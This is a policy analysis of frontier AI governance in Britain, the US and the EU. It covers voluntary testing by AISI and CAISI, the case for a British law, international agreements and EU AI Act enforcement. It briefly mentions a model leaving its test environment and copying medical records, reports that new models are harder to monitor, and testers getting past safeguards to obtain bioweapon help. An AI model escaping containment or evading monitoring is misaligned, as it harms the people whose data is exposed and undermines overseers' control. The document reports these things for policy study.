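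A third explanation is that the two governments want different things. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparative study from a Washington think tank, says the Trump administration has focused on winning the AI race, particularly against China, and on removing rules that might slow American companies. The policy documents it cites date from July 2025 to March 2026, before the June order, and a reader of them would expect Washington to leave developers alone.

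In June it did the opposite. RANE, a risk intelligence firm, warned that the new restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Officials may have thought it more important to keep a powerful hacking tool away from China. But if rivalry with China can justify both leaving companies alone and controlling their releases, it cannot explain why the government moved from one to the other. The government's stated preferences are not a much better guide to its policy. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing of the September accord, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Ten days later the task force told the same companies that reporting was compulsory.

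Shared priorities help explain what the two countries have in common. Both governments want growth from AI and fear driving investment away, which is probably one reason neither has passed a general frontier law. Their differences come mainly from the tools they use, and jurisdiction determines how far each government's decisions reach.

### Have the two systems converged?

There is a good case that the two systems have converged. In both countries, specialists in a government institute test new models with the developers' permission, and the public sees only part of the results. In June 2025, Shamir and Khullar (2025) saw the renaming of both institutes as part of a wider turn from safety towards innovation and competition, in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*. A year later, RUSI attributed both name changes to "securitisation", in which officials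 present an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group should decide it outside ordinary politics.

The accounts differ on motive, but both fit the testing stage well. Halyard would have much the same experience with CAISI as with AISI. It would negotiate an agreement, give the testers a few weeks of access, and receive a confidential list of problems to fix.

The two systems are similar until the testers find something serious. Halyard decides what to do about a finding from AISI, but if the finding comes from the NSA, Halyard also has to consider what the Commerce Department might do. When Trump signed the June order, the Foundation for American Innovation argued that the order's voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of prior approval, and by the end of the month it said events had proved this right. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called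 the result the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. Both judgements date from the height of the crisis in June, but the approval of early customers continued into the autumn.

The two systems are harder to compare on secrecy. RUSI accepts that governments can have good reasons to examine models, and objects mainly to a classified threshold. It contrasts this with the EU, where a published law sets out when officials may demand information or carry out an evaluation. Britain falls between the two, because AISI publishes some of its findings but no British statute sets out when a company must cooperate. American state law requires developers to publish more about their precautions than British law does, so the secrecy is specific to the federal executive rather than typical of American regulation as a whole.

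Convergence was a fair description of the two systems in mid-2025 and is still accurate for testing. But an American official can now turn a request into an order, which is the change that matters most to a developer. The two governments are also unequal, because Washington could interfere with AISI's access to Halyard's model, while London could not do the same to CAISI.

Both systems could change again soon. The American task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force has commissioned a report on a wider range of risks than the June order covers, including biosecurity and the control of models. The September accord allows that Congress might eventually turn its measures into law. British ministers are considering compulsory testing, but in October the government was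 struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

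## Should Britain legislate before the United States does?

The EU, South Korea and three American states already have frontier AI laws, so Britain would not be the first to pass one. Ministers worry about legislating before the US federal government, which has authority over most of the companies whose models Britain uses. They argue that Britain could lose access to those models if it passed a law.

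There is little evidence that a modest law would make companies stop selling their models to British customers. AISI's access to models before they go on sale is much less secure, but the White House interrupted it in September 2026 even though Britain had no frontier AI law to object to.

### The ten gaps

MPs have made the fullest case for a law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing, on 13 October, at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. MPs then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said afterwards that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". The committee agreed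 its report, *Guardrails for growth*, four weeks later and published it on 18 November.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's argument is partly economic. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. By the same arithmetic, the low end of the range would be worth about £12 billion. The committee thinks that Britain will get these gains only if people trust AI, and that recent incidents have damaged their trust. That is plausible, but the OECD figures do not measure how much of the gain depends on trust, or how much trust a law would restore.

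The safety argument is stronger. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's defences. How much a British statute could do to close each one depends on where the developer, the model and the victim are.

| Gap | Position now | What a British law could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Developers set their own danger levels | Set levels for Britain, though some risks are hard to measure |
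| Access to models | AISI asks, and developers can refuse | Make access a condition of sale |
| Independent checks on safety claims | The public relies mostly on developers' own tests | Require checks by AISI or an approved firm |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | No specific rules | Bind laboratories in Britain directly, and foreign ones only through conditions of sale |
| Safety evidence before release | No requirement | Make evidence a condition of sale |
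| Incident reporting | No duty specific to AI models | Require reports from every developer that sells in Britain |
| Power to stop a model | No power designed for models | Stop sale and hosting in Britain, but not use abroad |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | No restriction on open weights | Bind British publishers and hosts |
| Liability and redress | Mainly negligence law | Change the rules in British courts |
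| Protection for whistleblowers | General employment law | Protect staff who work in Britain |

Britain can do the most about the last two gaps and incident reporting. If something like the Medicare breach had involved a server in Leeds, a duty to report would have required OpenAI to tell a British authority. The duty would add little work for companies, because they already have to investigate such incidents for their own purposes.

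The hardest problem to address is the release of open-weight models, which cannot be reversed. The AI Security Institute found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. If ministers kept a dangerous closed model out of Britain, they might have only a few months before anyone could download a similar one.

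A power to shut down a model has a related weakness. In September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Kelly (2026) reported the objection that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. A shutdown order could protect a British hospital from a faulty agent running in a British data centre. It would not stop a hacker in another country from using the same model against the hospital, and it would deprive the hospital of any help the model gave its own security staff.

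The requirement for safety evidence needs careful drafting. AISI's directors told Burnham in November that no known method ensures a model consistently does what its developers intend. A law that required proof of safety would therefore keep every frontier model off the market, unless officials accepted weak proof. Parliament could instead ask for evidence on particular dangers, such as how long testers took to get past a model's safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon.

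### Five approaches and a regulator

The committee does not expect one law to fill all ten gaps, so it recommends combining five approaches: specific rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for people who misuse models, and international cooperation leading to a convention.

The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of the domestic measures. British employers already have a similar duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires them to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable and leaves inspectors and courts to decide what that means in a particular factory. Such a duty on AI developers would cover dangers that Parliament had not thought of. But courts would have very little evidence of what a careful developer would have done in 2026, whereas factory inspectors can draw on decades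 of accidents and well-tested precautions.

Someone also has to enforce these duties. If Parliament gave AISI the power to fine companies, their engineers would have a reason to show its testers as little as possible. A separate regulator would let AISI keep working with companies voluntarily. But companies would still expect AISI's findings to reach the regulator, so the separation would only reduce the problem.

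Another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wants a different kind of law. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee's MPs and peers want to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk. Their concerns include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, and facial recognition in public places. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on systems that infer people's emotions and a duty of due diligence on both developers and the organisations that use their models.

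The two committees agree that developers bear too little responsibility. The human rights committee found that large developers can pass liability to their customers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent the harm. But its Bill would govern thousands of uses, most of which don't involve frontier models, and would affect many more companies. Ministers have already lost time by trying to put copyright and frontier safety into one Bill. A short Bill on frontier models would be easier to pass, though it would not address most of the harms in the human rights report.

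The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, and no AI Bill had followed by early December.

### Can Parliament set terms for AI sold in Britain?

Byrne responds to the worry about jurisdiction by saying that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He is right as a matter of law. Foreign carmakers and drug companies meet British standards to sell here, and the Online Safety Act already applies to American social networks. But Parliament cannot make a company sell in Britain, so the strength of any such rule depends on how much the company wants British customers.

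The timing of the test also matters. Suppose Parliament forbids Halyard, the fictional company in San Francisco, to sell its model in Britain until AISI has had 30 days to test it. Halyard launches the model in the United States on 1 March, gives it to AISI the same day, and starts selling it in Britain in April. For a month, hackers elsewhere can use the model, but British banks cannot use it to find their own weaknesses. AISI also gets the model later than it would under a good voluntary agreement.

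Parliament could avoid this by requiring access 30 days before a model's first release anywhere in the world. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government may have the model for up to 30 days before partners receive it, so AISI could test it during the same period without delaying the launch. This works only if the US government lets Halyard share the model with Britain while American officials are examining it.

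### The argument from access

On 6 December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that a new law could backfire if it meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin reports that Reynolds also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, and said no single country could pass such a law. In his view, proposing rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. The Guardian reported the same day that officials feared a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American tools.

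Losing access to American models could be serious for Britain. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. Without access, British officials would learn of such an advance later, possibly from an attack. Companies need the models too. Smith cites a flaw in PHP that OpenAI's tools helped to find in October. Experts estimate that 70% of websites use this programming language. Without American models, companies could turn to open-weight models from China, which are some months behind and would be even harder for British regulators to control.

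Still, Reynolds overstates the obstacle when he says no single country could pass a testing law. Britain could pass one, as other governments have passed their own frontier AI laws. His point makes more sense if he means that Britain cannot slow frontier AI development by itself. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) describes him as opposing laws intended to constrain the progress of AI. A duty to report incidents or protect whistleblowers would not constrain that progress, and the access argument gives much less reason to oppose it.

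Britain can also get some of the protection it needs without the newest model. In a press release about a paper on AI and hacking, the University of Surrey notes that the AI-assisted campaigns documented so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. The researchers argue that a country with limited resources gains more by fixing those weaknesses than by training its own advanced model. Their finding suggests that a short delay in getting a new model would do less harm than years of poor security, though they were not discussing an AI law.

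Not all senior officials talk about testing as Reynolds does. A day before his interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the Doha Forum that developers should give independent researchers access to models before commercial release. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and wanted it to cover open-weight models. By her figures, the world spends more than £2 trillion a year on AI and Britain spends £80 million on AISI, a ratio of 25,000 to one. Metreweli wanted independent testing to become an established requirement of AI development. Governments could pursue this through an agreement instead of a British statute, so she and Reynolds do not flatly contradict each other, but the aircraft and medicine checks she cited are compulsory.

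Ministers have also given weaker reasons for waiting. Breese reports that in September Narayan said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model here. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a prohibition. Even if training were illegal here, a model trained elsewhere, such as in Texas, could still do damage in Britain.

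Narayan (2026) was less categorical in a letter to Byrne on 23 September, saying the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October Narayan told the Commons that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. But testing is still voluntary, so British testers need those companies' permission to examine their products.

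### What Washington has done, and what ministers expect it to do

People often cite the Paris summit of February 2025 as the moment Britain aligned itself with the United States. About 60 governments and international bodies, including China, India and the EU, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but Britain and the United States refused. British officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Vice President Vance told the summit that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities rather than its safety, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening the rules on its technology companies.

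The two governments gave different reasons for refusing. Britain wanted more on security, while Vance wanted less regulation. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office said it was not aware of the American reasons. Three days after the summit, the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests that its interest in security was genuine. Britain's refusal is therefore poor evidence that it was following an order from Washington, though siding with the US may still have suited ministers. A Labour MP told the Guardian that Britain had little strategic room except to be "downstream of the US".

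Later that month the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed their AI Bill to align with the Trump administration. No public record shows that the administration had asked for a delay. If the report was right, ministers changed their plans because of what they thought the administration might do.

The Tech Prosperity Deal shows American pressure more clearly. The two governments signed the deal, a political commitment to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, during Trump's state visit in September 2025. American companies announced investments worth about £31 billion alongside it. The United States suspended the deal in December. According to press reports, American officials were frustrated by slow progress in wider trade talks, including on British food standards and the digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search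 engines, social networks and online marketplaces.

None of the reported reasons for the suspension was a frontier AI law. The suspension supports Reynolds's argument insofar as it shows that Washington will withdraw cooperation on technology to get what it wants on other issues. But it also weakens his argument, because Britain had refrained from legislating on frontier AI and lost the cooperation anyway.

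Britain has also resisted some of this pressure. It kept its digital services tax when it made a trade deal with Trump in May 2025, and it did not repeal the Online Safety Act when American officials called it censorship. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States over what it called the suppression of American speech. Two of them were British campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Ofcom opened its investigation into X the following month. So Britain can regulate a large American company and bear the consequences, although a visa ban on two campaigners harms the country far less than losing access to frontier models would.

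The best-documented pressure on AISI itself came in September 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises findings by Politico and Bloomberg that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report. A senior American official explained that the companies were American and that Washington wanted its own systems secure before partners saw the models.

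Anthropic appears to have complied, and did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. This was the second time in a month that it had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's report of the reversal, so AISI may have been without some models for longer.

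The episode is evidence of American power over British testing, but it does not show that a British law would provoke Washington to use that power. The White House acted for its own reasons, at a time when Britain was relying on goodwill. A week after the reversal, British ministers tabled their cyber security amendment, which could apply to foreign developers, and AISI was still evaluating OpenAI's newest model in November. But the amendment is narrow and has not yet taken effect, so this is only weak evidence of how Washington would react to a broader law.

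It is not known whether the secret American framework restricts what companies may share with foreign governments. The official quoted by Politico said the US-first rule had been "our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests a standing practice. The Straits Times described the October change as the reversal of a decision. Officials may have changed the rule for everyone or made an exception for Britain, and without the text British ministers cannot tell how secure AISI's access now is.

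### What Britain has to bargain with

Britain has about 69 million people and produces roughly 3% of the world's output, which makes it a valuable market but not one that any developer needs to survive. California's economy is somewhat larger, and the EU has more than six times as many people. A company deciding whether to stay would compare its British profits with the extra cost of complying with British law. That cost would be low if Britain required documents the company already produced for California or the EU, but it would rise quickly if Britain required something unique, such as a different test on a different timetable.

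AISI's expertise is a better asset. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which developers could then fix. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use its Inspect software. But a threat to withdraw this expertise would have little force. Inspect is free to download, so Britain cannot easily withhold it, and a company that lost AISI's help could turn to the American non-profits and public bodies that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe as growing competition.

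AISI's American connections are also less useful than they were. The British and American institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 to develop tests together and exchange staff, and the Tech Prosperity Deal promised more cooperation between AISI and CAISI. Neither document created a legal right to see a model. Since June 2026, the NSA, but not CAISI, has been among the agencies leading American policy on new models. Britain's most useful link may now be GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, which has worked closely with the NSA and its predecessors since the 1940s.

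Parliament can regulate Google DeepMind more directly than any other frontier developer. It could regulate training and internal use in the company's London laboratories even if Google did not sell the resulting model in Britain. The AI Security Institute also has a research agreement with the company. But Google DeepMind did not give the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, even though the company has its headquarters in London. A law that applied only to work done in Britain would put the heaviest burden on the one frontier developer based there, and encourage Google to move that work to California.

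### What companies did when others legislated

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Meta refused to sign, but the Act applied to it anyway.

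California heard similar warnings in 2024, when its legislature was considering SB 1047 and OpenAI wrote that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Anthropic supported the milder SB 53 the following year, and the leading developers kept selling in California after that law took effect. This is limited evidence of how they would respond to a British law, because most of them have their headquarters and much of their staff in California, and leaving would cost them far more than leaving Britain. SB 53 also requires less of developers than compulsory testing would.

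Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI tested the threat more systematically in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. They found that 7% of releases were delayed or withheld in Britain and 11% in the EU, the figures Smith uses. Meta accounted for a disproportionate share, with about 15% of its releases affected in Britain and 26% in the EU. British customers never had to wait for the model then ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

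The causes of the delays and non-releases matter more for a new law than their number. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, most often data protection law, and particularly its rules on training with personal data. Britain and the EU have broadly similar laws on this, but the EU enforced its rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. Delays then became rarer, perhaps partly because regulators had clarified the rules. This favours precise requirements that a company's lawyers can read before launch over a broad duty to prevent harm with no guidance attached.

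The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. But its rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end, so it is too early to tell how companies will respond to European enforcement.

In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in Britain or the EU. The researchers concluded that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. The June export-control directive, which led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, fits that conclusion.

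### A law that allows for American pressure

This evidence supports an early British law, provided it is narrow at first. Parliament could require incident reports, published safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers without much risk to access. It could accept the frameworks that companies already write for California. It should not copy California's definition of a reportable incident, which did not cover the Hugging Face hack.

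Requiring companies to give AISI access is a harder decision. It would close the committee's second gap and stop companies from refusing for their own reasons. It would also affect companies caught between two governments. In September Anthropic had no legal duty to show Mythos 5.1 to AISI, so it could agree to an American request to withhold access without breaking British law. If British law had required access, the US government would have had to back down, issue a formal order, or leave Anthropic to choose between breaking British law and defying the American request. Trump's officials have already shown they are willing to issue orders, and an order forbidding access could leave AISI worse off than a request that lasted a few weeks.

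Parliament could reduce that risk by exempting a company from the duty when a foreign government legally forbids it to share a model. It could also create the power now and let ministers decide when to bring it into force, as British Acts often do. That would fit Burnham's position. According to Business Quarter, he wants an international agreement but has kept open the option of introducing protections before the talks finish.

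He cannot keep that option open for long without a Bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had still not become law more than a year after its introduction. If ministers introduced a frontier AI Bill in January 2027 and it moved at the same speed, it would still be in Parliament when G20 leaders meet that November. Parliament can pass emergency legislation in days, but MPs would have almost no time to examine the powers they were creating.

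## What have international agreements on AI achieved so far?

Governments have made many promises about AI since 2023, but very few that anyone can enforce. They made political commitments at the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi summits, and the United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a forum for debate. The Council of Europe's convention would bind its parties under international law, but too few signatories have ratified it for it to take effect. The EU's AI Act is in force, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine frontier developers under it.

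### What governments and companies promised at the summits

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. Both the United States and China signed. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop national policies based on those risks, cooperating where appropriate.

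Governments kept the first promise by producing the *International AI Safety Report*. The second promise, to develop policies based on risk, is almost impossible to break because the signatories accepted that their approaches would differ. Britain's voluntary testing, the EU's AI Act and the US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic could all count as such policies.

At the same summit, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test models before release. This promise was more specific, but companies only partly kept it, as AISI's early trouble getting access showed.

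Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024, mostly online. Its best-known result was a set of safety commitments from companies. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. They also agreed to set thresholds for acceptable risk. Companies that had not yet published a safety framework would do so before the following summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

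Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three of the main Chinese frontier developers, were not among the original 16 signatories. The British government had added more organisations by February 2025, according to the update history of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

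The evidence on compliance is mixed. Most of the large American developers had published a framework by the time of the French summit in February 2025, but several of the 16 companies missed the deadline. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

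Nobody outside a company can really check whether it keeps the central promise to hold back a system with unmitigated risks. Each company sets its own threshold and decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview off general sale is probably the clearest case of a developer holding back a model over its dangers. But Anthropic had its own safety policy before Seoul, so it might have done the same without the commitments.

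Governments also made promises in Seoul. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers aimed to propose thresholds for when a model's risks become severe before the summit in Paris. China did not sign this statement, although it had signed the vaguer text at Bletchley. Governments agreed no thresholds in Paris, and Britain and the United States refused to sign that summit's final statement.

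### The network of institutes

The countries that signed the Seoul Declaration also planned a network of government testing bodies. Their *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) lists steps that cooperation "may include", such as joint evaluations, incident monitoring and sharing information about models "as appropriate".

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have since run joint tests. In the first, several institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. This work is useful for any future agreement because two governments cannot enforce a common limit on dangerous abilities if their tests produce different results.

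Sharing information has proved harder. Britain and the United States both endorsed the Seoul statement, under which each government decides what is appropriate to share. The White House therefore did not breach it in September 2026 when it asked developers to keep new models from AISI. Australia also endorsed the statement, but still waited twelve weeks for OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach. A network of governments could have warned Australia sooner only if OpenAI had told one of them.

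### New Delhi

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 attracted many more signatories than Bletchley. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China, Britain and the EU, had endorsed the summit's declaration. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later figure of 91.

Secure and trusted AI is only one of the declaration's seven themes, which also include economic growth, science and wider access to AI resources. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes its principles as voluntary, and the text stresses respect for national sovereignty. A government would find it hard to break such a declaration, so there is little compliance to measure. The US had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, and its signature in New Delhi shows that it will still join a global AI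 statement that requires very little of it.

### The United Nations

In a resolution of August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Minkara, of the UN's Washington office, the panel's 40 members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society, serve until February 2029 and will report every year. Meetings of the Dialogue are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

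The Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

On 1 July 2026 the panel released its preliminary report, warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations (2026)). At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait". The first full report is due in 2027. The panel's scope is much broader than frontier risk, with themes ranging from the economy and the environment to democracy and child safety (UN News (2026)).

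Neither UN body can make rules. The resolution limits both to civilian AI. The panel is to write reports that inform policy without prescribing it, and the dialogue produces summaries of its discussions. An expert panel can still help governments reach a treaty. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed a climate convention two years later. But the US took part in the climate process from the start, and it voted against the AI panel.

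### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, places its obligations on governments. Each party agrees to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to all three, including tests before a system is first used "where appropriate". People whose rights an AI system has violated must have a way to complain and enough information to contest a decision that relied on the system. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

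National bodies would do most of the enforcement. Each party must appoint an independent authority to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention creates no international inspectorate or court, so governments that disagree about its meaning have to negotiate. A government can leave with little more than three months' notice.

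A government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention exempts national defence entirely. If the NSA used a frontier model to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, the US government could rely on one of these exemptions.

Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless developers test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception could cover some of the incidents of 2026. A model that leaves its test environment and copies people's medical records has interfered with their privacy, even if the developer never meant to release the model. The Medicare breach is a harder case, because investigators found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information.

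Private companies build nearly all frontier models, and the convention gives governments some choice in how they cover these companies. Governments must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government can either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which when it signs or ratifies.

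The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the declarations so far. Norway chose to apply the principles to companies, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. Britain and the United States have not declared a choice. Britain could perhaps ratify the treaty without placing any new duty on frontier developers, by arguing that its data protection and equality laws are already "appropriate measures".

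This choice was a compromise. Press reports during the talks said the United States and some other countries wanted to limit the treaty to the public sector. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reviewed the available negotiating documents and found that the level of protection had fallen during the negotiations. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, who examined the draft for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, proposed that all member states apply the convention fully to private companies. She hoped regular reports and peer pressure would strengthen it over time.

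The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026, when Council of Europe officials announced that Albania had joined. The signatories include Britain, the United States, the EU, Canada and Japan, but not China. The EU ratified it on 15 May, but no other signatory had done so by late October.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last of these ratifications came in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

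Britain could therefore help bring the first AI treaty into force without waiting for the US. The treaty would do little directly for frontier safety, since it gives nobody the right to test a model. But its parties can add further agreements on specific issues, which could in principle include frontier AI.

### The EU's rules for the largest models

The AI Act is the law of one bloc, the 27-country EU, and it binds companies directly. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It therefore covers Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco just as it covers Mistral AI in Paris. A British start-up that builds a product on OpenAI's model is not usually responsible for the model itself unless it modifies the model heavily.

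The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", mainly those trained with more computation than the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but the Commission decides.

The developer of such a model has four main duties:

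- evaluate the model, including by trying to break its safeguards
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack

These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts turn them into procedures in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code agree to examine four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks around the time of its launch, but they don't need the office's approval to launch.

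The Code also fills part of the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed in California's SB 53. Signatories should make a first report within five days if their model contributes to a serious cyber-attack, even if nobody is hurt.

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

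### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes

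€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

For Halyard, the fictional company with revenue of $2 billion, the maximum fine would be $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can commission independent evaluations with access to a model's source code. AISI has to negotiate for much more limited access.

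These powers began on schedule on 2 August 2026, six days after the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force. The Omnibus mainly delayed a different part of the Act, on high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment and credit scoring. It also banned, from 2 December, systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. It left frontier developers' core duties on systemic risk unchanged.

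The AI Office may have too few staff to use its powers fully. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, while AISI, which has no enforcement role, has more than 100 technical specialists. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

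The hacks that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer have become the first test. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A company can be fined just for refusing to answer such a request.

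The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

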